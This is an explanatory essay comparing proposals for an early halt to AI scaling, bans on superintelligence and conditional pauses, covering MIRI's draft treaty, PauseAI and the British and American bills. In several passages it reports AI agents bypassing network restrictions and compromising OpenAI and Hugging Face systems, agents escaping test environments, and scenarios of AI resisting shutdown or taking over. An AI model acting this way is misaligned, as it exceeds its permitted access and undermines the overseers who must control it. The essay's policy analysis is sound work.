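# Arguments for halting frontier AI scaling well before superintelligence

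## What would an early halt stop, and who calls for it?

Since 2023, some researchers and campaigners have asked governments to stop the training of more capable general-purpose AI systems. The strictest, chiefly the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and the campaign group PauseAI, want training to stop now, at or below the level of models already in use. They fear that AI much smarter than people would escape human control and kill everyone. They also believe nobody can tell beforehand where the danger threshold lies, meaning the capability above which an AI system could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Other groups share the fear, but some of them would prohibit only superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and others would stop training only after someone has measured a danger.

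### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. It is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (called parameters or weights) that together turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Engineers start with random values and run a program that repeatedly adjusts them so that the network gets better at predicting the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing. This is the main training run, or pre-training. Post-training comes next and can include reinforcement learning, in which the program strengthens whatever behaviour led to a good answer or a finished task. Inference means using the finished model, which leaves the weights unchanged.

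*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says that frontier models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights and stresses that their workings remain effectively opaque. Nobody can give a model a goal by editing its weights or say with certainty why it made a particular choice.

Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. A common rule of thumb gives the figure for a main training run:

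training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of text fragments processed)

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each fragment the network reads. Reading the fragment takes about one multiplication and one addition, and working out the correction to the parameters takes about four more operations. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion fragments therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

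More compute has tended to produce more capable models because a larger network can hold more patterns and more text gives it more patterns to learn. Prediction error falls fairly smoothly as parameters, data and compute grow together, and models with lower error have generally done better at tasks such as programming and mathematics. But algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run two years from now could match one that uses nine times as much compute today. Models could therefore keep getting more capable under a fixed limit on FLOP.

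By late 2026 developers were running frontier models as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that in July, during internal testing at OpenAI, such agents bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's own systems and those of the AI platform Hugging Face. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview that Patel (2026) published in November, Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government arriving within a year if nothing slows development.

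### Three policies

An early halt is a cap on general-purpose AI training imposed now, before anyone knows where the danger threshold lies. Its advocates usually express the cap in FLOP, because an inspector can estimate the size of a run before it starts. But such a cap rules out every run above it, including those that would have been harmless.

A superintelligence ban prohibits building a superintelligent system, whatever the size of the training run that produces it. The best-known call for a ban is the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories want development prohibited until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The statement sets no limit on training compute.

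A conditional pause is a commitment to stop only when someone has measured a specified dangerous capability. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* presents a similar idea, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Under this treaty, states would pause AI once AI safety institutes (public bodies that study and test advanced models) determine that the risks of AI, including loss of control, have become unacceptable.

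Suppose a company plans a general-purpose model with ten times the training compute of its best existing one. An early halt would forbid the run. A conditional pause would allow it unless tests on this model or an earlier one had already triggered the commitment to stop. A superintelligence ban would forbid it only if the model would count as superintelligent, which someone would have to judge before the run ended. The policies also differ in the burden of proof. An early halt blocks training until someone shows it is safe, while a conditional pause allows training until someone shows it is dangerous. A superintelligence ban also requires proof of safety, but only for projects that meet its definition.

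Christiano's proposal does not fit this scheme. He wants the laboratories to pause further algorithmic progress now and resume only once they can protect their weights and research secrets from theft.

### From a six-month pause to an open-ended halt

The demand for a pause reached a wide public in March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with 31,810 signatures to date, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and joined by all key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories could not quickly agree. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared, externally audited safety protocols that would make compliant systems "safe beyond a reasonable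 doubt".

Work on AI systems at or below the level of GPT-4 would have continued. The letter stated that it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general, and it urged developers to make existing systems more accurate, interpretable and robust. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023) added that the call did not mean banning all AI research or the use of systems already on the market.

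The letter already contained part of the later argument for an early halt. Its signatories objected to a race towards "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities", meaning abilities that appear in larger models and that no one predicted from smaller ones. They also quoted OpenAI's statement that at some point independent review and limits on the growth of compute might become important, and replied that this point had come. They did not say what should happen if six months passed without adequate protocols.

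Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of MIRI, refused to sign for a related reason. He wrote in TIME on 29 March 2023 that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but that the letter was "asking for too little" to solve the problem. The signatories had worried about AI that competes with humans at general tasks, while Yudkowsky thought what mattered most was what happens after AI becomes smarter than humans. He argued that the key thresholds there might not be obvious and that nobody could calculate in advance what would happen when. If he is right, a fixed-length pause does little by itself, because the laboratories would then resume moving towards a threshold they still could not see.

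PauseAI turned the demand into a standing policy. The proposal that PauseAI (2024) dated 9 October 2024 would allow the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if their safety can be guaranteed. A system counts as more powerful if it meets any one of three criteria:

- it has more than 10^12 parameters;
- its training used more than 10^25 FLOP;
- its developers or regulators have reason to expect capabilities beyond GPT-4's.

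Without the last criterion, algorithmic progress could let a small, efficient model surpass GPT-4 while staying under both numerical limits. PauseAI also concluded that nobody should ever train such systems if alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend, has no solution. Even a controllable system would need strong democratic control before anyone built or deployed it.

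An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would administer all this. New training runs above a certain size would need its approval, and PauseAI suggested a threshold of a billion parameters, a thousandth of the size at which the pause itself applies. Deployments would also need approval, after outside testers had looked for dangerous capabilities, although PauseAI warned against relying on such tests alone. The proposal excludes narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. PauseAI urged individual countries, above all the United States, to act immediately. But it did not expect any country to hold back for long while rivals went on, so its main goal was a treaty among all members of the United Nations.

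A version that PauseAI (2025) dated 4 February 2025 dropped GPT-4 from the headline and asked for a temporary pause on training "the most powerful general AI systems". In a later fundraising appeal, PauseAI described its public demand as a pause on advanced general-purpose AI development, eventually anchored in a binding treaty. The change of wording makes sense because a limit at GPT-4 would have held the frontier in place in 2023, but by 2025 it would have required new models to be smaller than many existing ones. According to a note in MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and by 2025 there were an estimated 30 or so.

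In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would develop goals its makers never intended and would almost certainly end human life. The word "anyone" is politically important because, if the danger does not depend on who builds the system, a halt that binds only careful companies or friendly states fails. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, puts the conclusion into legal language. Shortly before the book's release, Aaron Scher, a researcher at MIRI, named it as a core motivation for such a treaty in his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*.

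### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed plan for an early halt is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues, all members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, published in November 2025. They present it as a description of how the prohibition demanded in the Statement on Superintelligence could work in practice. Article I forbids each party to develop or deploy superintelligence by any means. It also forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), on the grounds that it is uncertain when further progress would produce such a system. MIRI and the supporters of a superintelligence ban therefore have the same aim, but they disagree about whether restraint must begin at the superintelligent system itself or at the ordinary-looking training runs that might lead to it.

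Article II of the draft agreement defines superintelligence as AI with cognitive performance so far beyond human level that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not apply that definition to a model that does not yet exist, so the article also includes a presumption that any AI development that breaks the agreement's limits without authorisation is an attempt to build superintelligence, regardless of whether the developer meant to build it or could have.

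The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues prohibits new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. They set this cap below the training compute of several existing models because nobody knows what scale of training would become dangerous. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report it, hand over the code and data for inspection, use only approved methods, and get the consent of both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs need no permission. Models that predate the agreement may stay in use, and their owners may train them further, up to 10^23 FLOP.

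The draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover training methods that would significantly advance general-purpose systems towards superintelligence or sharply cut the compute they need, as well as more efficient AI chips and techniques for spreading a training run over scattered machines. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that if only compute were limited, better methods could keep making AI more capable.

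Enforcement depends mainly on hardware. Owners would have to move any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. At the speed given in the draft, 16 such chips running at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would need roughly a week to reach the level at which monitoring starts and two years to reach the prohibited level. Someone hiding one small cluster would therefore make slow progress, at least with today's methods, so inspectors can concentrate on finding larger ones.

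An Executive Council, made up at first of the United States and China, would govern the agreement by unanimous decision. A technical body under it would track chips and revise the thresholds. The parties could impose sanctions on a state or company that tried to build superintelligence and, if other means failed, carry out narrowly targeted cyber or military operations against it. A party would have to give twelve months' notice before leaving, during which the others could make sure it kept no capacity to pursue superintelligence.

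People could keep using current models under an early halt, though large clusters of chips would be monitored. The draft allows AI for medical diagnosis, scientific discovery, industrial automation and self-driving cars, and the technical body could authorise specialised training runs for narrow safety or medical purposes. The halt would stop the next generation of general-purpose models. Scher and colleagues concede that this means giving up real benefits. They also expect costs to industry and financial markets, the loss of the American lead in AI, and some risk that governments would abuse the surveillance powers that verification requires.

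The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for ending it, including an alignment research field that has solved its problems reliably for years, established agreement that the methods for aligning superintelligence work, and strong controls on misuse. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short.

The definition of an early halt says "now", but this plan would take time to adopt. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not exist, and MIRI describes a path to it in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips at home. Later they would notify each other of major training runs, and only after that negotiate verifiable limits. The early stages would not stop any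 large training run, so they would use up some of the time that the halt is meant to save. The drafters believe that the agreement would suffice if it came into force today, but they warn that advances in capabilities or methods could make it less effective.

Soares restated the position in October 2026, in an interview with Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*. Mint reported that he called for a halt to the training of general-purpose AI and for research on narrower applications, such as cancer research and safer self-driving cars. Taken literally, this goes further than MIRI's draft, which would still permit general-purpose training under 10^24 FLOP. According to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026), he also said that with an unlimited budget he would buy up the chip supply chain and close it to AI developers. The July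 attack on Hugging Face, involving about 700 OpenAI agents, had given him some hope because it publicly demonstrated parts of his argument without, as far as anyone knows, causing lasting harm.

Soares estimates a more than 50% chance that humanity has less than a decade left. Few prominent researchers give such a high estimate. Mint reports it alongside one of around 10% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The case for an early halt does not depend on an estimate as high as Soares's. Scher and colleagues argue from a 10% chance of extinction, which they consider unacceptable by the standards that governments already apply to nuclear power.

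## What would a ban on superintelligence alone prohibit?

A ban on superintelligence has to define which systems it covers. By the end of 2026, supporters of a ban had offered definitions in a public statement, a British bill and an American bill. These definitions differ enough that the same model could be lawful under one and criminal under another.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement, whose signatories want nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the text in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*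 and explained why he had signed it.

Scientists alone could not end this ban. If researchers agreed that they could control a superintelligent system, but most people still did not want one because it would leave them without work or political influence, the ban would remain. The signatories did not say how broad the scientific consensus must be or who would decide whether it existed.

More than 32,000 people had signed the Statement when Mowshowitz wrote, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Mowshowitz, who had declined to sign the 2023 pause letter, reads the Statement much more narrowly, as prohibiting only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence, so ordinary model development could continue. He adds that the Statement's loudest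 critics do not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecasts a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development in that time.

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, thought the Statement was pleasant to sign only because nobody had explained how it would work. He argued that governments would need a global body with enormous power to stop every developer worldwide. He would not have publicly objected to a permanent ban, but the promise to lift the ban once the technology was safe bothered him more, because he could not see how existing research could continue in the meantime. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, answered that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of a public statement, but a court cannot convict anyone without a definition of what is banned,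 and in 2026 legislators had to supply one.

### The British and American bills

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a worldwide ban, drafted the British bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. The bill followed incidents that summer in which AI agents escaped their test environments (Mondaq, 2026). ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft from before the introduction, defines a system as superintelligent if it could do grave harm to British security through its power to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. This definition makes no comparison with human intelligence. Sobel's version uses almost the same words, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

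Under the draft, a person would commit an offence by intentionally working to develop such a system, or by acting with reckless disregard for the risk of developing one. Individuals could face life in prison, and companies a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The Home Secretary would also have to seek an international agreement to ban superintelligence everywhere, because the offences do not cover work done wholly abroad.

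Sobel relied on the Ten Minute Rule, a procedure that gives backbenchers a few minutes in the Commons to argue for a bill of their own. Such bills rarely pass without government support, and the government refused to back this one. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were still considering narrower measures against national security risks. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). Parliament scheduled the second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November. Before that date, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that the bill would not get much further.

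Burnham has since accepted much of what Sobel says about the problem, but not his solution. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The next day, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* set out four principles, none of which prohibits any system, for an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good.

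The American bill is broader. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it in the Senate on 23 September and in the House on 24 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily pause advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce both measures. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill counts an AI system as superintelligent if it outdoes people at cognitive work in most fields, or if it could destroy humanity or strip it of power. Individuals who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

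The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes endorsements of the bill from a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both versions were still in committee when Democrats won control of both chambers in November. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and Sanders intends to revive his in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Even a Democratic Congress would have to get the bill past President Trump, who has ruled out mandatory licensing of new models.

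### The case for banning the outcome

Supporters of these bans fear a system that nobody can stop, and they want the law to ban that system explicitly. A limit on training compute tracks the danger only indirectly, and governments would have to keep lowering it to offset algorithmic progress. A definition based on what a system can do needs no such correction, because it applies equally to large training runs and small, efficient ones.

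Such a ban would also leave most AI legal. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, stresses in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (September 2026) that AI in general is vital for defence, science and economic competitiveness, and wants that work to continue. A signatory of the Statement made a similar case in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), arguing that a ban would redirect the industry's effort towards useful tools. Hospitals, armies and most software companies could support such a law without giving up anything they now use, which helps explain why Bannon and Rice signed the same text.

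The ban might also constrain companies before anyone can measure superintelligence. Several leading companies openly say they are trying to build it. If trying were a crime, as it would be under the British bill, their directors could hardly keep announcing that goal to investors or hiring people to pursue it.

Miotti's main argument is that slowing AI development only delays the danger. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" AI development in September, he replied that simply slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat at hand". Slower development would still end in a system that no human can control. If superintelligence built in 2029 would kill everyone, postponing it to 2034 would only give people five more years. A permanent ban would prohibit building it at any time. Under the American bill, as Landes points out, Congress would have to pass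 another law to undo the prohibition, so developers could not wait for it to expire.

Miotti overstates this. Extra years would lower the risk if researchers used them to learn how to control such systems, or governments used them to negotiate a treaty. His argument is strongest against a voluntary slowdown that companies could end without meeting any condition. It does not apply to MIRI's halt, which is open-ended too.

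Backers of a ban accept that a ban in one country would not be enough. Lord Hunt, a former Labour minister, argues that even the states leading the race would endanger themselves, because they could lose control of military systems that depend on AI. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as proof that rival states can agree to outlaw something they all fear. He also notes that Britain has regulated powerful technologies before they fully existed. These precedents make a treaty more plausible, but nobody has a test for superintelligence comparable to the laboratory test that identifies a nerve agent from a sample.

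### Would a ban cover a model that equals human experts?

Would a ban on superintelligence alone prohibit a model that matches human experts in most fields, including programming, law and biology, and has never resisted control? The model stops when someone tells it to, and testers have never caught it deceiving anyone.

The Statement's ban would not cover a model that only equals experts, because it applies to AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Even a model that clearly beat every expert in half of all fields would remain legal.

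The American answer changed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar issued on 3 September, included any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The imagined model plainly meets that test, and some existing models might too. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

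According to press accounts, the bill as introduced covers only systems that exceed human abilities. Whether that includes a model that only matches experts depends on which humans a court uses for comparison. A model that equals a specialist in each of most fields surpasses the ordinary person in nearly all of them, and it surpasses each specialist in almost every field outside their own. It would therefore be a superintelligence if the standard is the average adult, but not if the standard is the best expert in each field.

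The second American test is whether a system could destroy or disempower humanity. Like the British definition, it concerns what a system is able to do, so a record of good behavior is weak evidence that a system falls outside either one. A model that has never tried to evade the police may still be capable of it. To find out, the developer would have to test how well the model does when asked to try.

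The British definition may also cover systems that few people would call superintelligent. It does not require the system to act on its own, so a very good hacking tool used by criminals could arguably count, even if it could do nothing else. An earlier proposal, ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, was narrower on this point, since it described systems that can "autonomously compromise national security". Under the 2026 bill, whether the expert-level model is legal would depend on how well it hacks and persuades, and on how much damage a court considers serious.

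The developer could not have settled any of this before training the model. None of the three definitions refers to something measurable at that stage, such as the size of the run, and MIRI objects to bans of this kind because developers learn what a model can do only after training it. ControlAI's draft partly addresses this with an offence of recklessness. A court could convict a developer who took a substantial and unreasonable risk of producing superintelligence, even if the run did not produce it. The law on dangerous driving is similar, but drivers know roughly how speed affects the chance of a crash, and developers have no comparable knowledge about the next training run. The drafters evidently expect some accidents, because they provide for a scheme under which developers who took the required precautions could report an unintended result without fear of prosecution.

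It may be too late to enforce the ban after training, so a useful law has to stop a project earlier. A British court would normally order the destruction of the model's weights, and the American department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. But the British definition covers systems that can defeat the police and the armed forces, which the government would rely on if a developer, or the system itself, refused to comply.

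### Precursors and the American pause

The British bill therefore regulates what it calls precursors, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention controls the chemicals used to make nerve agents. One of the bill's precursors is computing power. The Home Secretary could require major suppliers of AI computing capacity to record who uses it, how much they use and for what purpose. But the draft does not cap how much computing power a developer may use.

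The bill also lists four skills that would bring a system closer to overpowering a state: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. They count only if the system can exercise them without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to filter their training data and design their rewards to avoid strengthening these skills, and manage related abilities that might contribute to them. If a project materially improved one of the four anyway, a court would presume that it had carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence, but the prosecution would still have to show that the developer had behaved unreasonably. The draft treats deliberately training a model to hack better on its own as the more serious offence of helping to develop superintelligence, which carries a possible life sentence.

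The rule on automated AI research comes closest to an early halt. It would make it a crime, with the same penalties, to work intentionally towards AI systems that carry out a substantial part of AI research with material autonomy. This would affect work already under way. According to The Straits Times, Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". A company could stay within the law by having a person approve the aims and methods before each major stage of the research.

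The Home Secretary could also order a developer to stop an activity for up to six months at a time if one of the four skills had reached, or was approaching, a level that threatened national security. This would in effect be a conditional pause for a single company, and it could apply even if the company had broken no rule.

These clauses still fall well short of a general cap. Under the British bill, a company could train a model with ten times the compute of its best existing one, as long as the supplier recorded the run and the company took the required precautions. The new model could be far better than its predecessor at mathematics or medicine.

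How much room this leaves depends on whether a model's general ability can improve without improving the four listed skills. A model that gets better at writing software will probably get better at breaking into it, so a strict Home Secretary could use the rules on spillover to block many large training runs. Developers could object that the draft requires the burden of the precautions to be proportionate to the risk.

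The American bill places similar restrictions on systems that could help create superintelligence. Sanders's office said the ban would also cover systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands", according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. The imagined model has never subverted a shutdown command, but again that does not prove it cannot.

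The pause in the American bill goes much further than any precursor clause. It covers systems whose training took at least 10^25 operations. Until the new department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one. The pause would be an early halt while it lasted. Its threshold is ten times higher than MIRI's, but it is stricter on existing large models, which MIRI would let their owners keep training up to a limit. The developer of the imagined model would also know in advance that a training run reaching 10^25 operations was illegal, whether or not the result would be superintelligent.

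The pause would end once the department was running and its rules were in force. Unlike the Statement, the bill would not require scientists to agree that anything was safe, so an administration in a hurry could hire the staff, publish weak rules and let large training runs resume. After the pause, companies would need the department's authorisation to develop advanced models and its approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department's head would adjust the 10^25 threshold every year.

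## Why do early-halt advocates say the danger threshold cannot be located?

MIRI's researchers doubt that anyone could know where to set a limit such as the one in the American bill. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a November 2025 MIRI post explaining the caps in the institute's draft, compares AI development to driving through fog towards a cliff. The driver has almost no idea how far away the cliff is, so the right decision is to brake hard at once.

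David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who has urged people to stop AI while they can, made much the same case in his newsletter in 2026. He pictures a runaway train in fog, borrowing the fog from Yoshua Bengio. MIRI's driver knows there is a cliff ahead, while Krueger grants that there may be none. But if there is one, he argues, it could be anywhere, and only someone moving very slowly would see it in time.

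### The argument in six premises

The comparison is persuasive partly because a driver loses little by braking and everyone knows what happens to cars that go over cliffs. Neither point is obvious for AI. The full argument needs six premises, and each can be tested by asking a different question.

| Premise | Question that tests it |
|---|---|
| 1. An AI system above the danger threshold could cause a loss that nobody can reverse, such as human extinction. | How fast could AI pass from manageable to uncontrollable? |
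| 2. Nobody can tell in advance how much more training would reach the threshold. | Can anyone predict new abilities from the size of a training run? |
| 3. There is a real chance that one of the next few generations of models will reach it. | Can tests show that a model is close to the threshold? |
| 4. If developers carry on until the danger is plain, there will be too little warning, or too little time, to stop. | Would there be warning signs, and would anyone act on them? |
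| 5. The risk of that loss outweighs the benefits that a halt would give up. | How far short of an unknown threshold should one stop, and would stopping later be better? |
| 6. A limit must apply to something inspectors can measure before a model exists, and training compute is the best measure available. | Where should the cap lie, and could states keep an agreement based on it? |

Conclusion: governments should cap the compute used for general-purpose training now, at a level that existing models suggest is safe.

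MIRI's post focuses on what nobody knows and why the limit should apply to compute. Krueger says more about warning and the time it takes to stop. Scher and colleagues defend the claim about costs by comparison with nuclear safety. Nuclear regulators guard strictly against accidents hundreds of times less likely, and millions of times less deadly, than the extinction that Scher and colleagues fear from AI.

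### Four kinds of ignorance

A driver in fog lacks one piece of information, the distance to the edge. AI developers lack four.

Early-halt advocates have no complete list of dangerous capabilities. Companies and governments mostly look for a few obvious ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body, gives the example of a system that can explain clearly how to make a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Krueger thinks this focus on weapons and hacking neglects dangers that nobody has thought of. Similarly, a chess player facing a much stronger opponent can expect to lose without knowing how, because the opponent also sees any attack the weaker player can foresee and chooses a different one.

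Krueger would therefore treat any very intelligent general system as a possible threat, but he thinks a system trained only to play chess or Go is probably safe, however well it plays. He rejects some common reassurances about general systems, such as the claims that people could simply unplug the computer or that a system that forgets every conversation cannot carry out a long plan. A clever system that noticed its poor memory might pay someone to build it a better one.

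The chess comparison assumes that the AI is already much stronger than its opponents. How strong it must be would still be unknown even if the list of dangerous capabilities were complete. Models already help programmers find security flaws, and nobody knows how good a model must become at this before it could defeat a state's defences. The Frontier Model Forum says that setting limits directly on risk is harder still, because there is no historical record and the failures may be of a new kind. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), a report on the opinions of 166 experts, notes that thresholds already play a key role in AI regulation, but that it remains unclear which ones would be appropriate or how to set them.

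MIRI does have a candidate for a level that nobody should reach, which is an AI system able to do AI research by itself. Such a system could be dangerous without any skill at making weapons, since it might quickly produce much more capable successors. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before that point. They cite independent experts whose median forecasts for reaching it range from 2028 to 2033.

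Even if governments agreed that automated AI research was the danger and knew how to recognise it, they would not know how much training compute produces it. Developers can estimate a large model's prediction error by training several small models and extrapolating from how the error falls as compute grows. But that error measures only how well a model predicts text. To infer research ability from it, someone would have to link the error to test scores, then show that the test reflects what the model can do in a real laboratory. MIRI calls the second step notoriously difficult.

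The curves also assume fixed methods and data, but both are improving quickly. MIRI's researchers think that solid predictions might become possible once a halt had stopped that progress. If so, developers might have to halt before anyone could work out where they should have halted. The experimental evidence is mixed on how well developers can predict particular abilities today.

No one is sure how capable existing models are, either. Test results often predict performance on real work poorly. Testers may fail to draw out an ability a model has, and they seldom study how a model behaves within a wider system of people and software. By late 2025, AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons.

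Early-halt advocates say we don't know what kinds of danger lie ahead, at what level of capability they begin, how much capability additional compute will add, or how capable today's models are. Progress on one of these problems may do little for the others. For example, a perfect test of today's models would measure their current capability, but we still wouldn't know the level at which models become dangerous.

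### Why the limit falls on compute

MIRI's researchers would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when a dangerous model might already be impossible to contain. Inspectors therefore need a quantity they can check before such a model exists.

Training compute meets that need fairly well. A developer can estimate it before a run begins, so is unlikely to cross the limit by accident, and outsiders can check it by monitoring chips. Compute also rises with cost and, roughly, with capability. MIRI also lists its weaknesses: a small run with good data and methods can produce a better model than a large run with bad ones, nobody knows exactly how much post-training and extra computation during use add to capability, and experts have not fully agreed on how to count operations.

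This is a good argument for measuring compute, but it does not settle the level or date of the cap. A government could accept all of it and still set the limit at a hundred times the compute of any existing model. Supporters of a conditional pause could add that developers could increase compute in small steps and test each model before training the next. MIRI's worry about timing is decisive only if one step could take a model from apparently harmless to impossible to contain, or if the tests would miss the change.

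MIRI's researchers also do not claim to know that their own cap is safe. They describe 10^24 FLOP as a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence with that much compute and the methods available when the agreement begins. They are also betting that secret research after that date would not make superintelligence possible below 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for monitoring. One reader of the post on the forum LessWrong replied that 10^20 FLOP might be enough. The reader estimated that a single H100 chip could do that much computation in about 27 hours, thought this would be very impractical for any government to prevent, and wanted a plan that does not depend on preventing it.

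Not knowing where danger begins is a reason to doubt any cap, as well as a reason against further scaling. If people knew nothing about the threshold, they would have no more reason to trust a cap at 10^24 FLOP than one at 10^20 or 10^28.

### What MIRI concedes about existing models

The cap is less arbitrary than this suggests because MIRI does place some models below the threshold. In a November 2025 post, it said it believed that the frontier models of the time "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense". The case for an early halt depends on this belief, though an opponent could quote it as an admission that a halt is premature. If existing models might already be over the threshold, stopping at or near their level would offer little protection, and governments would have to consider withdrawing them. Millions of people had used those models without a catastrophe, which is decent evidence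 that similar training with similar methods is survivable.

The concession is in tension with MIRI's doubts about testing, because anyone who struggles to tell how capable models are cannot be certain that they are harmless. MIRI responds by leaving a margin for error. It hopes that the unacceptable level of capability is higher than that of the best existing AI but does not know how much higher, so it recommends holding new models below the frontier.

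The judgement that current models are safe also applies only to the models that existed when it was made. Christiano believes that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face went almost as an attempted AI takeover would (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). The main differences, in his view, were that the agents did not see people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely. Soares remarked in October that the attack had apparently done no lasting harm, but that remark was about one incident and was not a new judgement that current models are safe. The later MIRI's draft agreement takes effect, the more models it would leave in use that nobody at MIRI had seen in November 2025.

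### The time it takes to stop

Krueger expects AI development to continue for some time after efforts to stop it begin, as a train keeps moving after the driver brakes. The American government would first have to decide to stop and open talks with China and perhaps a few other countries. Those governments would then have to agree on how to stop and bring in the rest of the world. He expects this to take a long time, partly because he thinks nobody will work out the details until the great powers make the problem a priority.

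The longer the delay between the decision and the halt (the stopping lag), the earlier governments must decide. Suppose developers will reach the danger threshold in 2032 and a worldwide halt takes three years to arrange. Governments must then decide by 2029, when the best models might still look harmless. If the lag grows to five years, they must decide by 2027.

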